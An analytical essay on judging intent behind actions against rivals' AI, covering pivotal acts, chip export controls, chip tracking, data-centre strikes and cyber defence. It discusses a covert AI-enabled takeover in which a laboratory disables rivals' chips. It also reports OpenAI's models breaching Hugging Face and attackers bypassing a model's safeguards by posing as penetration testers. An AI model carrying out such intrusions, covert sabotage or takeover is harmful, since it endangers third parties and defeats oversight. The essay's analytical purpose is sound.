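A forcible pivotal act depends on surprise. If the laboratory announced it, rivals could hide their chips and governments could seize the laboratory. Practising would also be risky because, as Yudkowsky notes, people would notice failed attempts to burn all GPUs. But to reassure outsiders, the laboratory would have to tell them in advance so that they could examine the plan, object to it and check the safeguards. It could consult its own government privately, but if the government agreed, the act would become state sabotage, and foreign observers would have no more reason to trust it. If the government refused, the laboratory would have to abandon the plan or defy the government.

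If the laboratory acts without notice, an outsider has to trust its motives, its control of its AI and its conduct after it has won. Suppose the outsider is 80% confident that the laboratory means well, 80% confident that a well-meaning laboratory controls its AI, and 80% confident that a well-meaning laboratory in control of its AI would not abuse its victory. Overall confidence is then about 51%. With stakes this high, an observer may need 95% confidence overall, which would require more than 98% on each point.

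Control may be the hardest of these to establish. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. During those days, investigators could not have learned from OpenAI whether the attack was deliberate, because OpenAI did not know it was involved. Outside assessors inside a laboratory might help, but they could also reveal the plan.

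A sincere laboratory might also accept risks that everyone else would refuse. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept a powerful AI that could perform a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He would accept this risk because he believes that almost everyone will die otherwise. A government that did not share that belief would have good reason to stop him, even if it thought his motives were pure.

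A takeover for private gain would begin in the same way as a defensive intervention. The laboratory would hide its best model, find out where its rivals kept their chips, disable them all at once and announce that there had been an emergency. All of this is about as likely from an aggressor as from a defender, so it should hardly change an observer's mind. Better evidence would come afterwards, if the laboratory destroyed its own chips too or handed its AI over to an international body. But rivals could rebuild their chip factories, so the laboratory would need to keep its AI to go on stopping them, and the danger it had acted against could return if it gave the AI up. As long as it kept the AI, observers might learn its true intentions only when they could no longer resist.

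### The unilateralist's curse

Good motives do not make the decision to act correct. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several groups that all want to serve the common good, any one of which can act alone. If an action is in fact harmful, and each of *N* groups has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it beneficial, the probability that at least one group acts is

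1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If ten groups each independently have a 5% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With twenty groups it is 64%. The most optimistic group decides for everyone, so harmful actions happen too often even if nobody is selfish or biased. An observer who sees one laboratory act while nine others, equally capable and well-informed, hold back should suspect a mistake, even if its motives are beyond doubt.

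The formula assumes that the groups make errors independently. Laboratories whose staff have read the same essays may well share the same errors, in which case the chance that at least one acts is closer to 5%. But their agreement would then also be weaker evidence that they are right.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that groups in this position should become less willing to act alone. They could share their information, demand a larger expected benefit before acting, or defer to a majority vote or an existing institution. In the example with ten independent groups, the chance that six or more would wrongly vote for the act is about three in a million. As a precedent for collective restraint, American microbiologists stopped research on recombinant DNA in 1974 until they agreed on safety rules at the Asilomar conference the following February. However, a vote on a pivotal act would warn the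 laboratories targeted by the act. Bostrom and colleagues also ask whether everyone affected by an action should have a say, which would mean nearly everyone if the action were destroying the world's GPUs.

The unilateralist's curse also applies to vetoes. If a treaty needs ten signatures and each government has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, the treaty has a 40% chance of failing. Yudkowsky could fairly say that this is why he doubted agreements. Unilateral action is also not always bad. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most others with access to them would presumably have disapproved, and Bostrom and colleagues accept that such defiance may have done more good than harm historically. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action more strongly. But the public could read the papers and judge for itself, whereas people would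 have to live with the destruction of the world's chips whatever they thought of it.

### Acts that need less trust

A laboratory that wants to reduce the danger has other options. One reader of Critch suggested copying the best human thinkers into fast computers so that they could watch AI projects everywhere and intervene only where necessary. This would destroy less property than burning GPUs, but outsiders would still have to trust the watchers. Outsiders need much less trust when they can inspect a proposal and turn it down.

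| Act | What outsiders can check beforehand | Whether they can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety method | The method and its results | Yes |
| Offering a defence, such as a tool that repairs security flaws | The tool, if its code is open | Yes |
| Demonstrating a dangerous ability to neutral experts | The demonstration | Yes, by ignoring it |
| Watching all AI projects and intervening in some | Very little | No |
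| Destroying every rival's chips | Nothing, if surprise is to work | No |

An aggressor could also publish a safety method to improve its reputation, so publication is weak evidence of good motives. The publisher's motives matter less here than they would in an attack, because other laboratories can test the method regardless. A defensive tool needs more caution, since a malicious supplier could include a backdoor into its users' networks. Users would need the code, the time to examine it and the ability to remove the tool later.

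None of these acts is pivotal by Yudkowsky's standard, because a careless developer can ignore the safety method and refuse the tool. The tool can still protect the hospitals, power companies and laboratories that install it, as long as defence can keep up with attack. If a cheap, easily hidden weapon could defeat every defence, the acts that outsiders can safely accept would not be enough to protect them.

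## Export controls, chip tracking and attacks on data centres

Governments already try to keep chips from one another, though nobody has destroyed every rival's chips. Compute interdiction ranges from refusing a sale to bombing a data centre. Outsiders can usually see more of it than of a sabotaged training run, because exporters need written rules to follow and a bombed data centre is hard to hide. Its purpose is harder to see, because each kind of action could plausibly be defensive or aggressive.

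| Action | What an observer sees | Defensive explanation | Aggressive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell chips | Published rules, and some of the licence decisions | Keeping chips out of weapons and dangerous projects | Holding back the rival's economy and keeping a lead |
| Tracking chips | A law or a product feature, but rarely the data collected | Catching smugglers | Mapping the rival's data centres |
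| Disabling chips remotely | Chips that stop working, perhaps without explanation | Stopping stolen chips or an AI out of control | Crippling the rival in a crisis |
| Seizing chips | Court papers or a customs notice | Enforcing an existing rule | Taking what the rival needs |
| Destroying data centres | Damage, outages and often a claim of responsibility | Stopping military operations that depend on them | Punishing the country or weakening its economy |

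A government can lift an export control in a day, but rebuilding a destroyed data centre may take years. Observers who wrongly trust a government that imposes an export control therefore have more time to notice their mistake than if it had attacked a data centre, so they can reasonably trust it on weaker evidence. The exception is a control that delays a rival just long enough to determine who builds very powerful AI first.

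### The stated purpose of the American controls

The United States has blocked sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, gave mainly military reasons at the time. It said China was using such chips to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. When BIS tightened the rules a year later, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) again gave the aim as limiting China's ability to modernise its military in threatening ways. Janet Yellen, then Treasury Secretary, said in April 2023 that the United States was not trying to gain an economic advantage or stifle China's modernisation.

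Three weeks before the first rule, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described a much wider aim. He said the United States used to be content with staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but for advanced chips "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible." With the military reason, an observer can ask whether a particular chip would help the Chinese army, but wanting the largest possible lead is a reason to ban any chip that helps anyone in China.

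The two aims are compatible. A government that thinks future wars will depend on AI may want the largest possible lead to feel safe, which is how a security dilemma starts. Because chips are dual use, it may also have to ban sales to civilian buyers. A frightened government is therefore about as likely as an ambitious one to impose a broad ban. Sullivan's speech is better evidence than Yellen's assurance, because announcing ambition alarms China. The speech is still not conclusive, because American officials also gain at home by sounding tough on China.

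By 2026 the wider aim appeared in regulations as well as in a speech. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it possible to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China, where the bureau had previously presumed it would refuse such sales. The rule cites the need to maintain American "technological superiority", and its conditions are meant to ensure that China's advanced computing does not exceed that of the United States.

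Some conditions fit a concern about military use. Sales to military users remain banned, buyers must screen their customers, and exporters must list remote users in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. Other conditions have little to do with the Chinese army. Exporters must show that the sales will not delay any American order or use factory capacity that American customers need, and shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of those to customers in the United States.

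Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries. In November 2026 BIS restricted this with a rule that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains in detail. The rule measures computing power in *total processing performance* (TPP), roughly the trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Suppliers need a licence to send chips to any data centre they know will provide more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H200 chips) to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

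Suppliers also need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the customer or its parent company has its headquarters in the United States. The exemption has a security rationale, because American courts can punish an American company more easily than a Malaysian one. It also gives American companies an advantage over Malaysian competitors.

BIS (2026) said when it announced the rule that it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, called the rule "typical economic coercion" and accused the United States of suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China's commerce ministry complained that the United States had stretched the idea of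 national security, and Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the ministry threatened countermeasures. A third country can learn little from a rival's protests, but the texts of the American rules give some support to the Chinese view that the United States is trying to hold China back.

China also cited national security when it began to require licences in April 2025 for exports of several rare earths, which carmakers and chipmakers depend on. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) describes the licences as retaliation for the American controls, and reports that the resulting shortages threatened factories in the United States and Europe.

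### Controls that governments trade away

Nvidia designed its H20 chip to stay within American limits on chip exports to China. The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the reversal was part of a deal in which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the American government 15% of their revenue from such chip sales to China. In December, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance, in return for 25%.

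The administration also temporarily gave up a rule about who could buy as part of a trade truce with China. In September 2025 it had extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. After the truce, it suspended the extension for a year from 10 November, according to the Federal Register (2025), although nothing about the companies had changed in those six weeks.

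Between December 2025 and May 2026 the Commerce Department approved sales of almost 880,000 AI chips to Chinese companies, according to House of Representatives committee figures reported in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, all of which are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) adds that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips, and that some buyers joined the Pentagon's list only after their licences were granted.

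These trades make the controls look less like a security measure, but not more aggressive. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40% chance that the controls are for security, a 40% chance that they are meant to hold China back, and a 20% chance that they are mainly something to bargain with. Suppose also that a government with either of the first two aims would have a 10% chance of selling the chips for a share of the revenue, and a bargaining government a 60% chance (these figures are invented). After the sale, the observer should put bargaining at 60% and the other two at 20% each, so security and holding China back are still equally likely.

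A government could also have strategic reasons for selling chips. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the United States wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. That dependence might slow the growth of China's own chip industry, so the explanation would not reassure a Chinese official.

Different parts of the American government also seem to have different aims. On 8 December 2025, the day Trump announced the H200 decision, federal prosecutors in Texas announced that they had broken up a network smuggling H100 and H200 chips to China and seized more than $50 million in Nvidia equipment and cash. The chief prosecutor said that the country that controlled such chips would control AI, and therefore the future. The prosecutors were enforcing a published law, so outsiders could check the legal basis for the seizure in court documents, but they could hardly conclude from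 it that the government considered the H200 too dangerous for China to have.

The disagreement continued in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict shipments to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to Newsday's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Commerce Department said in a press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule on remote access. With several departments pursuing different aims, the controls may not reflect any single intention that an observer could discover.

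Counting the chips that arrive in China does not help much either. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that by November Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China. An observer who saw only the deliveries might infer a strict American embargo, while the American government was approving sales of hundreds of thousands of chips.

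### Location tracking and the H20

American lawmakers proposed tracking the location of chips in 2025 as a way to catch smugglers. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May, would have required a way to verify the location of export-controlled chips. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring the idea. Tracking could be a milder alternative to a ban for buyers outside China, since a government that can confirm where chips are has less reason to refuse the sale.

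One method relies on the speed of light. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. If the round trip takes *t* seconds, the chip can be no farther away than

*d* = *ct* / 2

where *c* is the speed of light. A chip in Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so it cannot answer a server there in less than 30 milliseconds. A faster answer proves that the chip is somewhere nearer. A slow answer proves nothing, because the network may simply be congested. The test does not reveal what the chip is computing, and it does not require any ability to switch the chip off.

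However, Representative Bill Foster, a physicist, said in May 2025 that he was preparing a bill both to track chips and to keep them from starting up without a proper licence. On 31 July, about two weeks after the United States agreed to let H20 sales resume, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in the chip. The regulator cited the American proposals for tracking and said American experts had described Nvidia's location and remote shutdown technology as mature.

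Nvidia denied that its chips contained any backdoor that would let someone control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they had no kill switches either and should not have them, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. Nvidia would have denied a backdoor whether or not one existed, so its commercial interest is better evidence. The company could have lost customers worldwide if anyone had found a hidden switch. The regulator published no technical evidence for its suspicion, but Nvidia could not easily disprove it, because the chip has some 80 billion transistors and an update can change the software that controls it.

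The regulator's motives were unclear too. A government afraid of sabotage would investigate foreign chips, but so would one that wanted companies to buy Chinese chips or wanted more bargaining power. In the following weeks Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, which would have protected China from any backdoor but also helped Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei.

In August 2025 Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought smugglers might divert to China. The trackers were in the packaging or the servers, not in Nvidia's chips, so the report did not confirm the regulator's charge, but it made the suspicion look more reasonable. In December Nvidia said it had developed software that customers could choose to install to monitor their chips, including the chips' location. In November 2026 senators were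 still considering a bill that would have the Commerce Department track AI chips.

Customers would have less to fear from a system that could report a chip's location but could not accept a command to shut it down. Nvidia could let customers inspect the software, and the system could report only the country, since catching smugglers does not require a precise address. China might still object to a system that helps enforce a ban it considers hostile, but it would have less reason to fear sabotage.

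No government is publicly known to have switched off a rival's AI chips remotely. The nearest example is a contingency plan that Bloomberg reported in 2024, under which the Dutch company ASML and its Taiwanese customer TSMC could remotely disable the world's most advanced chipmaking machines if China invaded Taiwan. An invasion would be visible to everyone, so outsiders could tell whether the condition for disabling the machines had been met. Nobody has announced a similar condition for disabling AI chips.

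### Attacks on data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting. The sites rented computing power to ordinary businesses, and the outages affected banks, payment companies and the ride-hailing service Careem.

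Iran's Fars news agency said the attack in Bahrain was meant to identify the role of data centres in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. This was a weak justification, since a state that claims to be attacking a military target should know beforehand what the target does. Iran had some basis for suspicion, because Amazon is one of four companies that sell cloud computing to the American military under a large contract. But Iran published no evidence that these sites were used for military work.

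Under the laws of war, a civilian building becomes a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it brings a definite military advantage. The attacker must also avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with that advantage. An outsider can often judge this from photographs of a bridge or a barracks, but a data centre may hold a bank's records and an army's on neighbouring machines, and the operator can move either to another country within hours. An operator such as Amazon may know which customers were using a building on a given day, but it has commercial and legal reasons not to say.

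In the same days, Iran also hit airports, ports and hotels in the Gulf, and these targets are more informative about its intent. The pattern looks more like an effort to put pressure on the economies of states that host American forces than a campaign against military computing. There is also no public evidence that Iran was trying to stop anyone from training a model. Iran could reasonably claim that it was defending itself against the United States and Israel, but the buildings it hit were in countries that had not joined their attack.

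Other governments did not judge the data centre attacks separately. The UN Security Council resolution of March 2026, on which Russia and China abstained, condemned Iran's whole campaign of attacks on its Gulf neighbours. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) treats the drone attacks as an early example of states degrading a rival's AI by force. It lists other ways to degrade a rival's AI, including cyberattacks and economic coercion, and inputs that a state could attack, such as electricity, water and skilled workers. Its model shows what a hostile state could target, but the attacks' effect on AI does not establish that Iran aimed to degrade it.

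An attacker can also destroy data without touching the building. During the June 2025 war, a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow, widely thought to have links to Israel, said it had destroyed the data of Iran's Bank Sepah because the bank financed the Iranian military. The bank does have military ties, but it also serves the public, and customers had trouble accessing their money. Here too, the attacker described the target by its military use and did not mention the civilians who depended on it.

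### Making a restriction testable

A government could design a restriction so that outsiders don't have to rely only on its word, for example by publishing the threshold above which the restriction applies. The United States already does this, and its January 2026 rule requires independent laboratories to test samples of each shipment. Chinese buyers may not trust these laboratories because they must be headquartered in the United States, but a neutral laboratory could run the same tests.

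The tests can show whether a chip is below the threshold, but not why the government chose that number. How the number changes later is better evidence of the reason. A threshold meant to protect a lead can rise as American chips get faster, but one that marks a danger should stay where it is. If anything it should fall, because better algorithms let developers do more with each chip. The American limit has risen. In October 2023 a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence for sale to China, which BIS would presumably refuse. Since January 2026 BIS has considered sales of chips with a TPP of up to 21,000. By then Nvidia was selling much faster chips elsewhere, so the change looks like a return to the policy Sullivan had rejected, of staying a couple of generations ahead.

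Applying controls equally to all countries would be further evidence of defensive intent. The current American rules depend on nationality. In May 2026, BIS (2026) issued guidance that the licence requirement covers companies headquartered in China even when they operate elsewhere. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, published as BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), was closer to a universal system. It set licensing terms for chips worldwide and added controls on the weights of some advanced models, which are the numbers that make up a trained AI. But it placed close allies in a favoured tier and did not limit development in the United States. The Trump administration stopped enforcing it in May 2025 and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

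If the concern is that certain training runs are dangerous, a limit on them should also apply to American and allied laboratories, just as a sincere saboteur would stop its own comparable runs. But even an equal rule can favour whoever is ahead when it begins. For example, a worldwide ban on new AI chips would leave the United States with the largest stock of existing ones.

If a state said what would lead it to lift a restriction, the target could test the claim that the restriction is defensive by meeting those conditions. After the Gulf War, the Security Council promised to end its embargo on Iraqi exports once Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the American Secretary of State, said that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on these weapons. Because the Council had put its condition in writing,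 observers could see that the United States now wanted more than disarmament.

China has no comparable condition to meet. The trade truce under which both countries suspended some of their controls runs until 10 January 2027, and the dispute over chips was unresolved when the two presidents met in November 2026, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Outsiders would learn nothing about the military danger from an extension granted in return for soybean purchases. The United States could instead offer to license chips for any Chinese data centre that allowed inspectors to confirm it did no military work. China might well refuse such intrusive inspections. If it accepted and the United States still withheld the chips, third countries would have good reason to doubt the military justification for the controls.

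## AI in cyber defence

Cyber defence often reaches inside a rival's borders, whereas export controls work from outside by limiting what the rival can buy. A government that wants warning of an attack on its networks may break into the computers of the people planning it, and whoever discovers the intrusion has to guess what it was for.

### The cybersecurity dilemma

Buchanan argues in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that the security dilemma is severe in computer networks because serious cyberattacks need early preparation. Unlike a missile, which can be built at home and aimed later, a cyber weapon that does heavy damage to a chosen target usually requires access to that target beforehand, so that the attacker can study the system and fit the code to it. A state that wants only the option of striking back therefore has to break in well before any war, and whoever finds the intruder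 cannot easily tell whether the state is taking a precaution or planning an attack.

States also break into computers to defend their own networks. Buchanan describes how the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, dealt with a group of Chinese hackers that it called BYZANTINE CANDOR. The agency's network defenders asked its hacking unit for help. The unit first got into machines the group used as relays, and then into five computers from which the group launched its operations. It found source code, new tools and information about future targets, who included senior White House officials and employees of defence contractors. The NSA could pass this to the people and automated systems that protect American networks.

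The purpose of this intrusion is unusually well documented, but only because Edward Snowden leaked NSA files. A Chinese operator who had found the NSA on his computer would not have had those files, and would have had good reason to worry about what the intruder might do next. Buchanan points out that the attacks that erased data at Saudi Aramco, Sony and the Sands casino company needed no more access than a defensive intrusion does.

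According to Buchanan, leaders who discover an intrusion are likely to be influenced by how much they trust the intruding state, how important the network is, and how threatening they find intrusions in general. Only the choice of network is evidence about this particular intruder, but it can be good evidence. In an invented example, a state looking for warning of an attack has a 50% chance of entering the computers of its rival's hackers and a 2% chance of entering the rival's power grid. A state preparing an attack has a 10% chance of entering the hackers' computers and a 30% chance of entering the grid. A victim that was 25% confident of defensive intent should become about 63% confident if it finds the intruder in its hackers' computers, but only about 2% confident if it finds the intruder in the grid.

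Finding foreign intruders in a government's hackers' computers is more reassuring than finding them in its power grid, because it suggests a defensive purpose. But the government is less likely to disclose it, since it would be admitting that it has hackers. Third countries will therefore hear more about intruders in power grids.

Breaking into a network to prepare for a later attack, which the military calls *operational preparation of the environment*, is hard to distinguish from espionage. Scholars disagree about how dangerous this confusion is. In *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham consider whether discovering such preparations could push a crisis between the United States and China into war. Some scholars think a state might respond with force, while others have found little evidence that cyber operations cause this kind of escalation. So far, victims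 have mostly answered with cyberattacks of their own, and occasionally with arrests or sanctions.

### What cyber tools reveal

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Andrew Lohn (2025) of Georgetown University collects 66 arguments about cyber conflict and asks how AI might change each one. Lohn gives several reasons why observers struggle to infer intent from a tool or an intrusion. The same software can steal documents or destroy the machine they are on. An intruder in a military network may want to learn about coming attacks or to cripple the forces that would carry them out. Some intruders are trying to help, such as researchers who break into a company's systems to report flaws for a reward.

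Lohn adds that the intruder may not have decided on a purpose, preferring to keep its options open. This is a harder problem than secrecy, because better spying can sometimes uncover a hidden plan but cannot reveal how a government will use its access if the government has not yet decided.

Still, Lohn thinks people overstate the similarity between offence and defence. Removing flaws from one's own code and requiring a second proof of identity at login are defensive, while planting flaws in other people's code and wiping the part of a disk that a computer needs to start are offensive. The doubtful cases are those in which defenders look for flaws, break into systems to test them, or enter an attacker's network. Defence will look more like attack if AI makes these activities more central to security, but the two will be easier to tell apart if security becomes a contest between agents that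 strengthen code and agents that try to weaken it.

AI may also change what an early intrusion means. An attacker that can break in and do damage on the same day has less need to plant software in advance, so an intruder found waiting in a network would be somewhat more likely to be a spy or a defender than it is today. But faster attacks also leave less time for warning, and Lohn notes that states enter foreign networks partly to see preparations in time. This could lead to more defensive intrusions and more chances to misread them.

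AI companies also have to tell defensive from aggressive intent when they decide which requests their models should refuse. In July 2026 attackers used AI agents to enter Taiwanese government systems, where they compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports that the attackers got past the model's safeguards by describing the attack as an authorised penetration test, which is a break-in that the system's owner has requested to find weaknesses.

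The same month, Hugging Face, which hosts other people's AI models and data, tried to use leading commercial models to analyse the break-in by OpenAI's models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the providers' safeguards blocked the work because the records were full of attack commands. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run. Hugging Face was blocked even though it really was defending itself, while a false claim to be defending was enough in the Taiwan case. The safeguards may have been different, however, since investigators could not identify the model used in Taiwan.

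### How far a defensive action reaches

Observers can tell little about intent from the tools, so they may learn more from how far an action reaches into other people's systems. Outsiders need little trust in a defender that acts only on its own machines, but they have to trust it more as its actions reach further.

| Action | Whose systems it changes | What an observer can check | What stays hidden |
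|---|---|---|---|
| Proving one's own code secure | The owner's | The proof | Flaws the owner knows of in other software |
| Publishing a patch | Those of users who install it | The repair | How long the publisher knew of the flaw, and whether it used it |
| Stockpiling knowledge of flaws | None yet | At most, the rules for keeping or reporting flaws | The size and purpose of the stock |
| Repairing strangers' machines | Those of people who have not agreed | The repair code, and court papers if there are any | What else the repairer saw, copied or left |
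| Disabling an attacker's servers | The attacker's, or those of people it has hacked | The failure, and sometimes a published accusation | Whether the servers took part in attacks |

The safest kinds of AI cyber defence have grown quickly. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude, in a project with Theorem, had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. By comparison, specialists needed 20 person-years to verify a single operating system kernel, seL4. One of the new proofs shows that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

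A sceptic in Beijing can accept such a proof without trusting Anthropic, because she can run the checking program herself and read the exact property that the proof establishes. The proof also rules out any flaw violating that property that the prover might have wanted to keep for its own use. An aggressor could still prove only the software it relies on and leave its rivals' software alone, but this is difficult with open-source libraries, which rivals can use too. The proof does not cover other software. Claude had to find and fix bugs in some of the libraries first, and a model that can do that can also find bugs in code that the model's owner does not intend to fix.

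Publishing a patch similarly gives up a weapon, because the flaw can no longer be used against anyone who installs the patch. OpenAI (2026), for example, told a software vendor about the previously unknown flaws that its models had found in one of the vendor's products. Outsiders can examine a published patch, but they cannot see which flaws a company or government decided not to report. Publication also carries some risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw and then attack users who have not yet updated.

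Stockpiling software flaws does not touch anybody's machine, but outside observers can check almost nothing about it. Since 2017 the United States has had public rules for deciding whether its agencies report a flaw or keep it secret. Since September 2021 China has required makers of network products to report flaws to the government within two days. Either government could use what it knows to protect its citizens or to attack others. Even a stockpile kept with good intentions can do harm. The NSA had reportedly known of one Windows flaw for more than five years when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool for exploiting it in April 2017. The next month other hackers used the flaw in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted British hospitals.

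AI makes the size of a stock a poor guide to intent. If a defender finds flaws at a steady rate and reports all of them, the number still awaiting repair is

unrepaired flaws = flaws found per month × months needed to repair each one

Suppose a model finds 1,000 flaws a month and vendors take three months to repair each one. An honest defender would know of 3,000 unrepaired flaws at any time. A dishonest defender that kept another 300 for attacks would know of only 10% more, and no outsider could see the difference.

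#### Repairing other people's machines

In August 2003, a worm called Blaster was spreading through a flaw in Windows. About a week later, a second worm, Welchia, began entering computers through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster, downloaded and installed Microsoft's patch, and restarted the machine. Its unknown author had programmed it to remove itself in 2004.

Anyone who read Welchia's code could see that its immediate aim was to repair computers. But the worm scanned for new machines so heavily that it overloaded networks. It disrupted Air Canada's check-in desks, the US Navy and Marine Corps network, and the State Department's checks on visa applicants. The computers' owners had not agreed to any of this, did not know who had entered their machines, and had to check for themselves that the worm had left nothing behind. An AI agent that repaired flaws across the internet without permission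 would put owners in the same position, with the added difficulty that an agent can behave differently on each machine.

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) has removed malware from other people's computers in a way that gave outsiders more to check. In early 2021 hackers broke into many organisations through flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software and planted small programs that let them return. In April the Justice Department announced that a court in Texas had authorised the FBI to copy and delete these programs from hundreds of American computers without asking the owners first. The FBI did not fix the flaws or search for other malware, and it tried to notify the owners afterwards.

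In the second operation, which ended in January 2025, the FBI deleted malware called PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks. The Justice Department attributed the malware to hackers paid by the Chinese government. The FBI worked with French police and Sekoia.io, a French security company that had found a command to make the malware delete itself. The FBI tested the command beforehand to confirm that it did not affect anything else, and obtained nine warrants over about five months.

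To get a warrant, an agency must tell a judge in advance which machines it will enter, what it will do there and for how long, and the judge can refuse. Once the papers are public, owners and security researchers can compare the agency's stated plan with what it did. Researchers who have a copy of the malware can also test the deletion command. If the FBI had secretly left its own software on the machines, one of the thousands of owners might have found it and proved that the agency had misled a court.

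Warrants are weaker evidence to observers abroad. These were secret while the operations were under way, the judge heard only from the government, and they covered only computers in the United States. A Chinese official has little reason to trust an American judge. Sekoia.io handled this problem better by letting national authorities decide whether to clean the computers on their own territory.

#### Acting against the attacker

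Governments can also shut down the machines an attacker uses. On 26 August 2026 the US Justice Department seized the internet domains of QScan, a tool that searched for vulnerable computers, and QTRouter, which hid where traffic came from. Lee reports that the department named the Chinese contractor behind them, listed targets that included NASA and the US Senate, and said the contractor's clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army. Outsiders could not verify all of this, but they knew who had acted, under what authority and for what stated reason. Seizing a domain redirects an internet address and does not necessarily involve entering the server behind it.

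American military operations are much harder to check. Under a policy called *defend forward*, US Cyber Command disrupts hostile cyber activity near its source, often on foreign networks. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the policy rests on the theory that the technology itself forces states to keep exploiting one another's weaknesses, because any state that waits leaves the initiative to its adversaries. If this is right, frightened and ambitious states will both break into their rivals' networks all the time, so the break-ins are no evidence of whether a state's intent is defensive or aggressive.

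The details of an operation can still help observers judge its intent. The *Washington Post* reported in February 2019 that Cyber Command had cut off the internet access of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that spread political disinformation, on the day of the November 2018 American elections. The timing and target fit the claim that the aim was to protect an election. But the public learned of the operation months later, and the Russian side could not know whether the Americans had also entered other systems or had kept their access. In hunt forward missions, by contrast, another government invites American teams to look for intruders in its networks. The host can watch what the teams do and tell them to leave.

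### How China read American cyber models in 2026

On 13 September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named two American AI models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, in an article for the journal of China's internet regulator. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chen wrote that the models marked a point at which AI was making it much more efficient to find flaws and develop malware, and easier to turn both into weapons. He saw a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure.

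Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. Martin (2026) observes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen also left out China's own offensive operations. Chen was judging a threat by capability, as the intelligence services in Yarhi-Milo's historical cases did. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reasoned in much the same way in November, when it described China as "best placed" to launch AI-powered cyberattacks on Britain.

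Other Chinese commentary did make claims about intent. *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat* (Guo and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes Xiao Xinguang of the Chinese security company Antiy. He said that Western countries wanted to remain able to launch AI attacks at any time while denying their targets the right to build a deterrent.

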